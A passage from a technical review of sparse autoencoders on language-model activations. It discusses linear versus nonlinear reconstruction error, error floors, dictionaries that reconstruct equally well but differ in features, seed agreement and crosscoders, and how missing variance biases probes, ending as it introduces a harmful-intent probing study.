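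Engels and colleagues also chose one Gemma-2-9B SAE because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part of the error. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error about 0.59. The features learned from linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable, measured by how well a language model could predict from a written description where each feature fires.

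These differences are real but modest. Both new SAEs explained less than half of the variance in their training data, but the one trained on nonlinear error still explained about 41%. Nonlinear error therefore probably has some structure, although an SAE can also fit some noise. Linear and nonlinear error both raise the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, though linear error may have a slightly larger effect.

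Most of these results come from Gemma alone:

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| The activation predicts error size in most layers | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Nonlinear error's size is harder to predict than linear error's | The same three, pooled |
| Predictability of the error vector changes with width and L0 | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Nonlinear FVU is roughly constant as width grows | One middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B |
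| Large and small SAEs fail on the same tokens | Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B |
| SAEs fit linear error better than nonlinear error | Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B |
| Both parts add to loss in proportion to size | Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B |

Llama Scope has too few widths and L0 levels per layer to test the effects of either. The experiments did not include Qwen, Pythia or GPT-2.

### A model of the error

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which no small set of directions can contain. An SAE learns the most common features, and learns them imperfectly. Its error is then

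ε = unlearned features + dense component + introduced error

Introduced error is the difference between the learned features' true contribution to an activation and the SAE's estimate of it. The researchers suggest that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, while nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

They tested this on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features are known. They deleted features from the dictionary to imitate unlearned ones, added random noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

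The method therefore works when its assumptions hold, but they may not hold in a real model. It failed on artificial activations built from random directions instead of SAE features. Random noise in the output also cannot be predicted from the activation, whereas some real distortions, such as uniform shrinkage, are perfectly linear, so the method would count them as unlearned features or a dense component.

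### Features the SAE has not learned

The strongest evidence for unlearned features is that researchers can name some of them. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but *Resurrecting the Salmon* notes that an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Linear error also declines as dictionaries get wider, which fits this explanation because a wider dictionary has room for rarer features.

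Muhamed and colleagues show that the training text affects which rare features an SAE learns. They fine-tuned one SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on general web text and another on physics-related passages from the same source. For each token in a set of physics papers, they checked whether it was among the ten tokens most promoted by at least one feature. The physics SAE had such a feature for a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, even though both SAEs had the same width.

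*Resurrecting the Salmon* repeats the split into linear and nonlinear error with SAEs trained on medical text, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their error was smaller than that of Gemma Scope's SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of it, as one would expect if the specialised SAEs had learned features that Gemma Scope missed. But any improvement in reconstruction would cause part of this drop in predictability, because the unavoidable linear share of the error is about equal to the FVU.

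### Dense components

A feature that fires on every token permanently uses up one of the few active features an SAE is allowed, so training may leave such structure in the error. SAEs do learn some of it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and treats them as real structure rather than a training fault. But a component spread over hundreds of directions would need far more active features than an L0 of 60 allows.

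The extreme case is unstructured noise, which Gao and colleagues tested by training SAEs on random Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. According to Shi and colleagues, the error scaled as width to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the width would cut the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on GPT-2. Noise in a model's activations would therefore look almost like a constant error as width increases, but this experiment doesn't show how much noise real activations contain. Shi and colleagues describe the dense component as a proposed explanation, since no one has isolated it in a trained model.

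### Curved concepts

Some concepts lie along a curve or surface rather than a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week form a loop and colours lie on a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from one day to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

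Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, each explaining more than 85% of the variance, and found that many overlapping features each covered a short stretch of a curve. None of the SAEs reconstructed a whole curve with a small group of features all active together, though this is possible in principle. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

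For example, if activations lie on a circle and an SAE can use only one feature at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the variance unexplained. Eight leave 5%, and sixteen leave 1.3%. If two features can be active at once, four directions reconstruct every point exactly. Curved concepts therefore use up features but don't necessarily cause a permanent error, and a low FVU doesn't show that an SAE has represented a curve as one object.

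The larger cost may be that features spent on common curves are unavailable for rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a choice about how to divide N features among concepts:

total loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which concept i appears, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the SAE uses nᵢ features for that concept. Suppose pᵢ falls with the concept's frequency rank i as i^−(1+α). If each concept needs only one feature, the SAE learns the concepts in order from most common to rarest, and its total loss falls as N^−α.

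If concepts are curves, the loss on each might instead fall slowly, as n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the SAE lowers total loss more by adding features to common curves than by learning rarer concepts. Total loss then falls as N^−β, and the number of concepts found grows more slowly than the dictionary. In a simulation with just one such curve, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

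Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on toy shapes whose points also varied in distance from the origin, adding features soon stopped helping, and the SAEs did not keep dividing the shape into smaller pieces. If real concepts have that geometry, such shapes may take few features away from rarer concepts.

### Encoder mistakes and the sparsity limit

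An SAE's encoder chooses features in a single step and may choose badly. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a slower search that used the same dictionary and the same number of active features. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear FVU barely changed. Poor choices that this search could correct therefore account for only a small part of the reconstruction error.

This result makes it less likely that the encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. Inaccurate feature directions remain a possible cause, since a better encoder can't fix them. The sparsity rule is another possible cause, and it caused all of the error in the earlier toy example. The rule drops features based on how their scores compare, so a linear map can't fully predict the resulting error, even if the encoder always makes the best choice. Nonlinear FVU falls at higher L0, which fits this explanation,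 but more active features could also compensate for inaccurate directions.

### Why an error floor does not identify its cause

The error that remains in Gao and colleagues' scaling curves, however wide the SAE, is the error floor. In the fitted formula, it is a constant added to a power law in width. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at an L0 near 60, Shi and colleagues give the curve fitted by Engels and colleagues as

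FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × width^−0.317

| Width | FVU from the curve | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.311 | 0.125 |
| 128K | 0.251 | 0.065 |
| 1M | 0.219 | 0.033 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 |

At a width of one million, the floor would already make up about 85% of the error. The 16K SAE's linear and nonlinear errors are about equal, so its nonlinear FVU is roughly 0.16. If the nonlinear FVU stayed constant as width increased, about 0.03 of the 0.186 floor would be linear error that a wider SAE could not remove. In Engels and colleagues' model, this 0.03 is an estimate of the dense component.

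The floor also depends on L0, the number of active features. In Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), where k is L0. It is 0.199 for 32 active features, 0.188 for 64 and 0.167 for 256. Because allowing more active features lowers the floor, it isn't a fixed amount of noise in the activations. The match between GPT-4's 0.188 and Gemma's 0.186 may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different models, training methods and text.

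The fitted floor is also an extrapolation beyond the widest SAE tested. If the error fell as slowly as SAE error does on Gaussian noise, it would shrink by only about 15% between widths of 16K and 1M. With few SAEs to fit, such a slow decline is easy to mistake for a constant. The floor describes what current training methods achieve at practical widths. It can't be an absolute limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct any activation from a single feature.

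Even a perfectly measured error curve would fit several explanations. Noise, a dense component and a tight limit on active features could all produce a floor. The falling part is just as ambiguous because, in Michaud and colleagues' model, an exponent of 0.317 could be either α, which describes how quickly concepts become rarer, or β, which describes how slowly an SAE covers a concept that lies along a curve. Wider dictionaries would keep representing new concepts at a steady rate if the exponent is α, but would mostly add detail to concepts they already represented if it is β.

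## Why dictionaries with similar error can hold different features

An SAE with no reconstruction error can still have the wrong features, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Showing that an SAE has found a model's own features requires other evidence, such as tests on artificial data or agreement between separately trained SAEs.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

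Suppose the activations lie in a plane. Dictionary A has three features, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and dictionary B has three, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every point in the plane lies on one of A's directions or between two of them, so A can reconstruct it exactly from at most two features with positive strengths. B can do the same. Yet each feature in A is 60° from the nearest feature in B, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Under the usual matching threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no features.

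The dictionaries differ in how efficiently they rebuild particular points:

| Rebuilding the point (2, 0) | Active features | Strengths | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0° | 2 | 2 |
| Dictionary B | 60° and 300° | 2 and 2 | 4 |

If the model uses A's features one at a time, an SAE limited to one active feature can reach zero error only by finding A. A TopK SAE with two active features can reach zero error with either A or B, so its training doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty would favour A, because B needs twice the total activation strength.

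Delisle and Tan prove a related result for activations that all lie along one line in a space of three or more dimensions. Infinitely many TopK SAEs with two or more active features reconstruct such activations exactly. For any similarity threshold, however low, there are two such SAEs where the similarity between any active direction in one and any active direction in the other is below the threshold.

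*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, even when two encoders share the dictionary, they can activate different features on the same input while meeting the same limits on error and on the number of active features.

### Recovering known features

These proofs don't show how often training goes wrong in practice. Researchers can test this by building artificial activations from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they tested BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

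In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were common ones. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rare features.

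Sparse autoencoders can miss features for reasons other than rarity. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. TopK's advantage may be specific to artificial data, since it did not stand out in the tests on real activations described below.

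Error can still be informative about feature recovery when SAEs have the same width and L0. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. At an L0 of 20, variance explained and feature recovery ranked the SAEs in the same order. TopK had the highest variance explained (90%) and average best-match cosine (0.64), and Matryoshka had the lowest (77% and 0.31).

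Across different L0 values, lower error can go with worse recovery. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on a toy model that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions:

| Active features allowed | Squared error | Known features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

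On average, only about one of the 22 known features is active at a time, so the looser limits let the SAE build activations from unrelated directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a similar failure on artificial data in which features tend to occur together. In 200 training runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. They also used about ten times as many active features as the data contained.

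A feature can match a known feature's direction and still not work, because the encoder determines when it fires. Bal found that 17 of 22 matched features in one poorly trained SAE never fired when the known feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE.

### Baselines with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which part of the network stays at or near its random starting values:

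| Baseline | Part held random | Part that training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Feature directions | The encoder, which decides when features fire |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions, each kept at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The directions that score each feature | Firing thresholds and the decoder |

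If a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned real features, ordinary SAEs should do much better than these baselines. The researchers tested two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, training each SAE on 500 million tokens. These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| | Variance explained | Single-feature probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
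| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe column gives classification accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test transfers some feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description where the feature fires. The predictions were 90% accurate for the ordinary SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

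The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is stronger than these results support. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, but no baseline comes close on every score. Across models, layers and SAE types, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so a tie there probably reflects an insensitive test.

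The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because its feature directions can turn a long way towards real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. However, Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction has almost no chance of reaching a real feature exactly.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), the closest thing to a reply, compares SAEs by the effects of ablating their features. An ordinary dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. The paper attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. This suggests that learning when features should fire matters more than learning their exact directions, though the directions contribute something.

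The benchmarks may be part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that several common scores are noisy or don't track how well an SAE recovers known features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general.

### Agreement between random seeds

A random seed sets an SAE's starting weights. If the activations determined the features, SAEs that differed only in their seeds would learn the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. These SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward layer, not the residual stream.

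One study paired the features of different SAEs one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity. It counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same pairing and both had a cosine of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,000 features each, trained from different seeds, shared 42% of their features. When nine seeds were compared, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear interpretations, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

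Delisle and Tan report a much higher sharing rate of 66% for residual-stream SAEs on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. But their dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and their test compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one. Paulo and Belrose found that sharing falls as width or L0 increases and rises with longer training. A sharing rate, like FVU, is therefore hard to interpret without the SAE's settings.

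Lower error doesn't imply higher agreement. In Delisle and Tan's nine models, sharing ranges from 47% in GPT-2 to 66% in Llama-3.1-8B, although GPT-2's content FVU is much lower. Overall, the models with higher content FVU tend to have higher sharing rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. (These rates cover the whole dictionary. In several models, the features that most affect predictions recur far less often.)

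In a second experiment, Delisle and Tan kept the model fixed and added a small penalty on total feature strength to GPT-2's TopK SAEs. This raised sharing from 46% to 57%, while content FVU stayed at 0.139 and L0 at about 64. The result fits the plane example, where a penalty on strength distinguishes between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. They repeated the measurement for other sparsity rules:

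| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60% | 4% |

The last two rows have the same error but different stability. The L1 penalty gives the most stable features, but it needs almost three times as many active features as TopK to explain about 86% of the variance.

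The L1 penalty's advantage may not extend to image models. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports cross-seed consistency scores on DINOv2-B of 0.90 for TopK and 0.79 for ReLU. Matryoshka scored 0.67, although it explained nearly as much of the variance as TopK (95% versus 96%).

### What unstable features contain

Unstable features contribute less to reconstruction than stable ones. In GPT-2, unstable features fire on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To account for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable features still worsened both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

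The individual directions change more between seeds than the space they span. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and used them to approximate the unstable features of another SAE. This worked almost as well as using the second SAE's own main directions. Two SAEs can therefore describe the same part of the activation with different features, as dictionaries A and B do in the plane.

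The same effect appeared in a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered these in nearly every run. The other twenty lay in one plane, and the features learned for them reappeared only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Delisle and Tan scored the overlap from 0 to 1 for features that lean towards PC1. The score was 0.68 in GPT-2, where unrelated subspaces would average 0.59, and 0.27 in Pythia-6.9B, where they would average 0.03. The overlap exceeds chance in both models, but by much more in Pythia-6.9B.

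Seed agreement can also reveal a failure that interpretability scores do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on untrained transformers with random weights had features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some features again received high interpretability scores, but few were stable across seeds.

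### Reconstruction converges first

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers stop training when the error levels off, before the feature directions have settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The SAE's reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

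Liu measured agreement by finding each feature's best match in the other dictionary and averaging the cosines. The final average was 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. The random value was therefore about 0.30. It is above zero because the best of many random matches usually has a cosine well above zero. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case from short training runs, in which error appeared to have converged while agreement was within 1.5% of the random level.

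Korznikov and colleagues found a possible reason why dictionaries with similar error can hold different features. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its feature directions were still close to their random starting points. At that stage, two SAEs with different starting points would probably share few feature directions.

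More training reduces seed dependence but doesn't eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the training loss having many local optima, which are solutions that small changes cannot improve.

### Matching features between models

Cosine similarity can't match features between models such as Llama and Gemma, so researchers compare when the features fire. They run both models on the same text, record each feature's strength at every token, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the strengths of a feature from one model and those of a feature from the other. The correlation ignores overall scale, so two features that fire on the same tokens have a correlation of 1 even if one is always twice as strong as the other.

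Suppose a feature in one model has strengths of 0, 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0 on six tokens. A feature in another model with strengths of 0, 6, 0, 0, 4 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with it. A feature that fires only on the second token has a correlation of 0.80 with the first feature, even though it misses one of the first feature's two firings.

*Towards Universality* (2024) uses this method to compare Pythia with Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Each SAE has 24,576 features, and the comparison covers a million tokens of web text. Each Pythia feature's score is its highest correlation with any Mamba feature. With so many candidates, some high correlations are likely to occur by chance, especially for features that rarely fire. The comparison is also harder when the models use different tokenizers, because the two lists of feature strengths no longer line up.

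*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* pairs features by their firing patterns, then tests whether the paired directions have a similar arrangement in each model. The test, singular value canonical correlation analysis, reduces each set of directions to its main components and looks for linear combinations of them that correlate between the models. The study reports evidence of similar arrangements across several language models. This result covers only the paired features, so it doesn't by itself show how many features lack a good partner.

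*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several models into a common space and trains one TopK SAE there, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. The SAE has 32,768 features and an L0 of 32. Its FVU was 0.132–0.145 for the four models used in training and 0.106 for OLMo, which was added later without retraining the SAE.

The researchers then compared the inputs that most strongly activated each feature in different models. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.569, measured as the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of equal size, this means about 73% of each set also appears in the other. Random seeds can't explain the remaining difference, because all the models use the same dictionary. But the translation could create or remove some of the similarity.

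When each model has its own dictionary, the match rate between models should be compared with the match rate between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Suppose 35% of Llama's features have a match in Gemma. If two SAEs trained on Llama also match at 35%, the result is no evidence that the models have different features. If SAEs match at 80% within each model, the models probably do differ, although unequal reconstruction error could also lower the match rate between them. The within-model comparison needs to use the same matching rule, text, widths and L0 values as the comparison between models. A claim that two models are similar also needs a lower baseline, such as the match rate with a randomly initialised model.

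Public suites can inflate the within-model baseline if their SAEs all start from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that this is true of Gemma Scope, and they suspect that the shared seed helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Measuring seed agreement therefore requires at least one more SAE with a different seed.

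### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two sets of activations. Its encoder receives both activations for the same token, and its decoder gives each feature one direction in each set. Researchers can compare the two directions without matching separate dictionaries, but the features the crosscoder learns still depend on its random seed.

Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders with three seeds on four pairs of activation sets, all from Pythia-1.4B. They ranked features by how much the reconstruction error rose when they removed each one, and measured how many of the top 50 recurred with another seed. They then repeated the test with PC1 handled separately in both sets:

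| Activations compared | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, PC1 separate | Whole dictionary, standard | Whole dictionary, PC1 separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 with itself | 2.7% | 91.3% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Layer 12 with a copy that doubles PC1 | 3.7% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| Layer 12 partway through training and at the end | 2.7% | 93.0% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

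Removing a random direction instead of PC1 left top-50 sharing at 1–3%, so the improvement comes from PC1 specifically. Dictionaries trained with different seeds had reconstructed PC1 from different combinations of features, and those features dominated the ranking. Agreement across the whole dictionary hardly changed, so about a third of the features still did not recur. Handling PC1 separately also lowered content FVU from 0.35–0.45 to 0.27–0.31.

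Researchers often use crosscoders to find features that belong to only one of two models, but the number they find depends heavily on sparsity. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as exclusive if its direction for one model made up more than 90% of the combined length of its two directions. When they compared the earlier and final versions of Pythia-1.4B, 13.4% of the features in a ReLU crosscoder with an L0 of about 2,430 were exclusive to the earlier version, compared with 0.1% at an L0 of about 73. The TopK crosscoders had no exclusive features in any of the four model pairs.

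## How missing variance biases probes, detectors and feature counts

Reconstruction error can distort a result even when a study uses only one dictionary. A researcher who reads a concept from features instead of the activation misses any part of the concept that lies in the error term.

### From missing variance to a wrong reading

Suppose a model represents a concept, such as positive sentiment, along a direction w. The true reading for an activation is the dot product w·x. Because x = x̂ + ε,

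w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε

Someone who works only with features sees w·x̂ instead of w·x, so the reading is off by w·ε. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (3, 1, 2) and the reconstruction was (3, 1.32, 1.76). The squared error was only about 1% of the activation's squared length, but the reading for a concept along the second coordinate is 1.32 instead of 1, which is 32% too high.

Studies usually compare averages, for example between positive and negative reviews. For two groups of texts, A and B, averaging the equation over each group and subtracting gives

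true difference = measured difference + (mean w·ε in A − mean w·ε in B)

Suppose the true averages are 5 for positive reviews and 1 for negative ones. If the mean of w·ε is 0.8 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, the features give averages of 4.2 and 1, so the measured difference is 3.2 instead of 4. If the mean of w·ε is 0.8 in both groups, both averages are 0.8 too low, but the difference is still 4.

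### When the error averages out

If the mean of w·ε is the same in both groups, the error makes the measured difference less precise but does not bias it. Suppose w·ε has a standard deviation of 2 across texts, and each group has 400 texts. The measured difference then typically misses the true one by about 0.14, and using four times as many texts would halve that. More texts would not reduce the bias of 0.8 in the previous example.

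A researcher who relates the reading to another variable, such as how often the model refuses a request, needs both equal means and an error that is uncorrelated with the features. Otherwise the fitted relationship will generally be too steep or too shallow.

Training the decoder's bias pushes the average error towards zero over the training text as a whole, but doesn't make the average equal on tokens with and without a given concept. Suppose a concept appears on 1% of tokens and the SAE misses 5 units of it each time. Adjusting the bias leaves a mean error of 4.95 on those tokens and −0.05 on all others, so the overall average is zero but the two groups still differ by 5.

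Shrinkage is one common source of bias. If an SAE reconstructs every activation's deviation from the mean at 90% of its true size, it understates every difference between group means by 10%, but its FVU is only 0.01 because FVU squares the error. An L1 penalty instead subtracts a constant from each active feature's strength. If that constant is 0.5, true strengths of 3 and 0 become 2.5 and 0, which understates the difference. Strengths of 3 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.5, which preserves the difference but raises the ratio from 3 to 5.

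Unfamiliar text can also bias measurements, since an SAE trained mostly on English web pages may reconstruct French or medical text less well. A comparison between familiar and unfamiliar text then mixes a real difference with a difference in reconstruction. A feature-based measurement can miss a concept entirely if the dictionary has no feature for it and no combination of other features represents it. The linear part of the error may contain many such concepts.

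### Why a low FVU is no guarantee

An SAE can lose a concept entirely with almost no effect on its FVU. If the concept's direction holds 0.1% of the variance, losing it raises FVU by 0.001. The average direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations holds even less, about 0.024%, because they have 4,096 dimensions.

Such a direction can still separate two groups perfectly. Suppose the total variance is 4,000, so 0.1% of it is 4. Two equally large groups that sit 4 units apart along the direction, with no other variation along it, produce a variance of 4. A probe on the full activation could classify every text correctly, while a probe on the reconstruction might do no better than guessing.

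Total FVU is an even weaker guide where PC1 dominates. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the directions outside PC1 together hold 0.112% of the variance. An SAE could therefore lose almost nine-tenths of this content variance while its total FVU rose by only 0.001.

FVU does set an upper limit on the bias, but a loose one. If the mean error differs by δ between two equally large groups, that difference alone adds δ²/4 to the mean squared error. For a w of length one, the bias therefore can't exceed

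2 × √(FVU × total variance)

With a variance of 4,000 and an FVU of 0.01, the limit is 12.6 units, three times the gap between the two groups in the example. To halve the limit, FVU would have to fall to a quarter of its value.

### A false difference between two models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models represent sentiment equally strongly. The true difference between positive and negative reviews is 10 units in both models, but one model's SAE captures 80% of it and the other's captures 60%.

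| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 10 | 10 |
| Share captured by the SAE | 80% | 60% |
| Measured difference | 8 | 6 |

Model B appears 25% weaker than model A (6 versus 8). The bias can also reverse a ranking. If model B's true difference were 12, the difference measured through the SAE would be 7.2, and model B would appear 10% weaker than model A when it is actually 20% stronger.

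Comparing the SAEs' FVUs would not expose this problem, because FVU averages over all directions and the shares in the table concern only one. Model B's SAE could have the lower FVU and still capture less of the sentiment direction. Matching the two SAEs on width, L0 and content FVU makes a large discrepancy less likely but does not rule it out.

Activation scales also differ between real models, so a researcher would normally divide each difference by the spread of the readings. This removes the bias only if the SAE shrinks the spread by the same proportion as the difference. An SAE that loses the sentiment difference but keeps unrelated variation along the same direction would still make the model look weaker.

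### Probes on a few features

Probing experiments show how much usable information features lose. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on two sentiment tasks, a news-topic task and an emotion task. They averaged feature strengths over up to 64 tokens of each text, selected the features most informative about the label, and compared classifiers using those features with one using the full activation. The table gives mean accuracy across the four tasks, using the SAEs from their shared recipe.

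| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Full activation | Gap at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 3.0 |
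| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 4.2 |

Part of the gap in the last column comes from information missing from the reconstruction, and part comes from information in features that the classifier was not allowed to use. The limit on features probably matters a good deal, since accuracy in Llama still rose by almost four points between 20 and 100 features.

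Models with a higher content FVU tend to have a larger gap, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But hidden size predicts the gap equally well, and a larger hidden size could widen the gap even without reconstruction error. A hundred features replace 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama, so the limit on features is more severe in the larger model.

Within a single model, Qwen-2.5-7B, handling PC1 separately cut content FVU by a third, but accuracy with 100 features rose only from 82.0% to 82.9%, which closed about a fifth of the gap. So either most of the error this change removed had little to do with these four tasks, or the classifier had already found the same information in other features.

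Probe accuracy can also stay high despite the kind of bias in the two-model example. If an SAE captures 60% of every sentiment reading, the positive reviews still have the highest readings, and a classifier trained on those readings learns a lower cutoff. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the measured difference between the groups is 40% too small. A good probe score is evidence that the features distinguish the groups, but not that they measure the size of the difference correctly.

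### Probes on the whole reconstruction

Training a probe on the reconstruction instead of on selected features removes the limit on features and isolates the information the SAE has lost. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025, using layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to detect prompts with harmful intent. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around the model's refusals.

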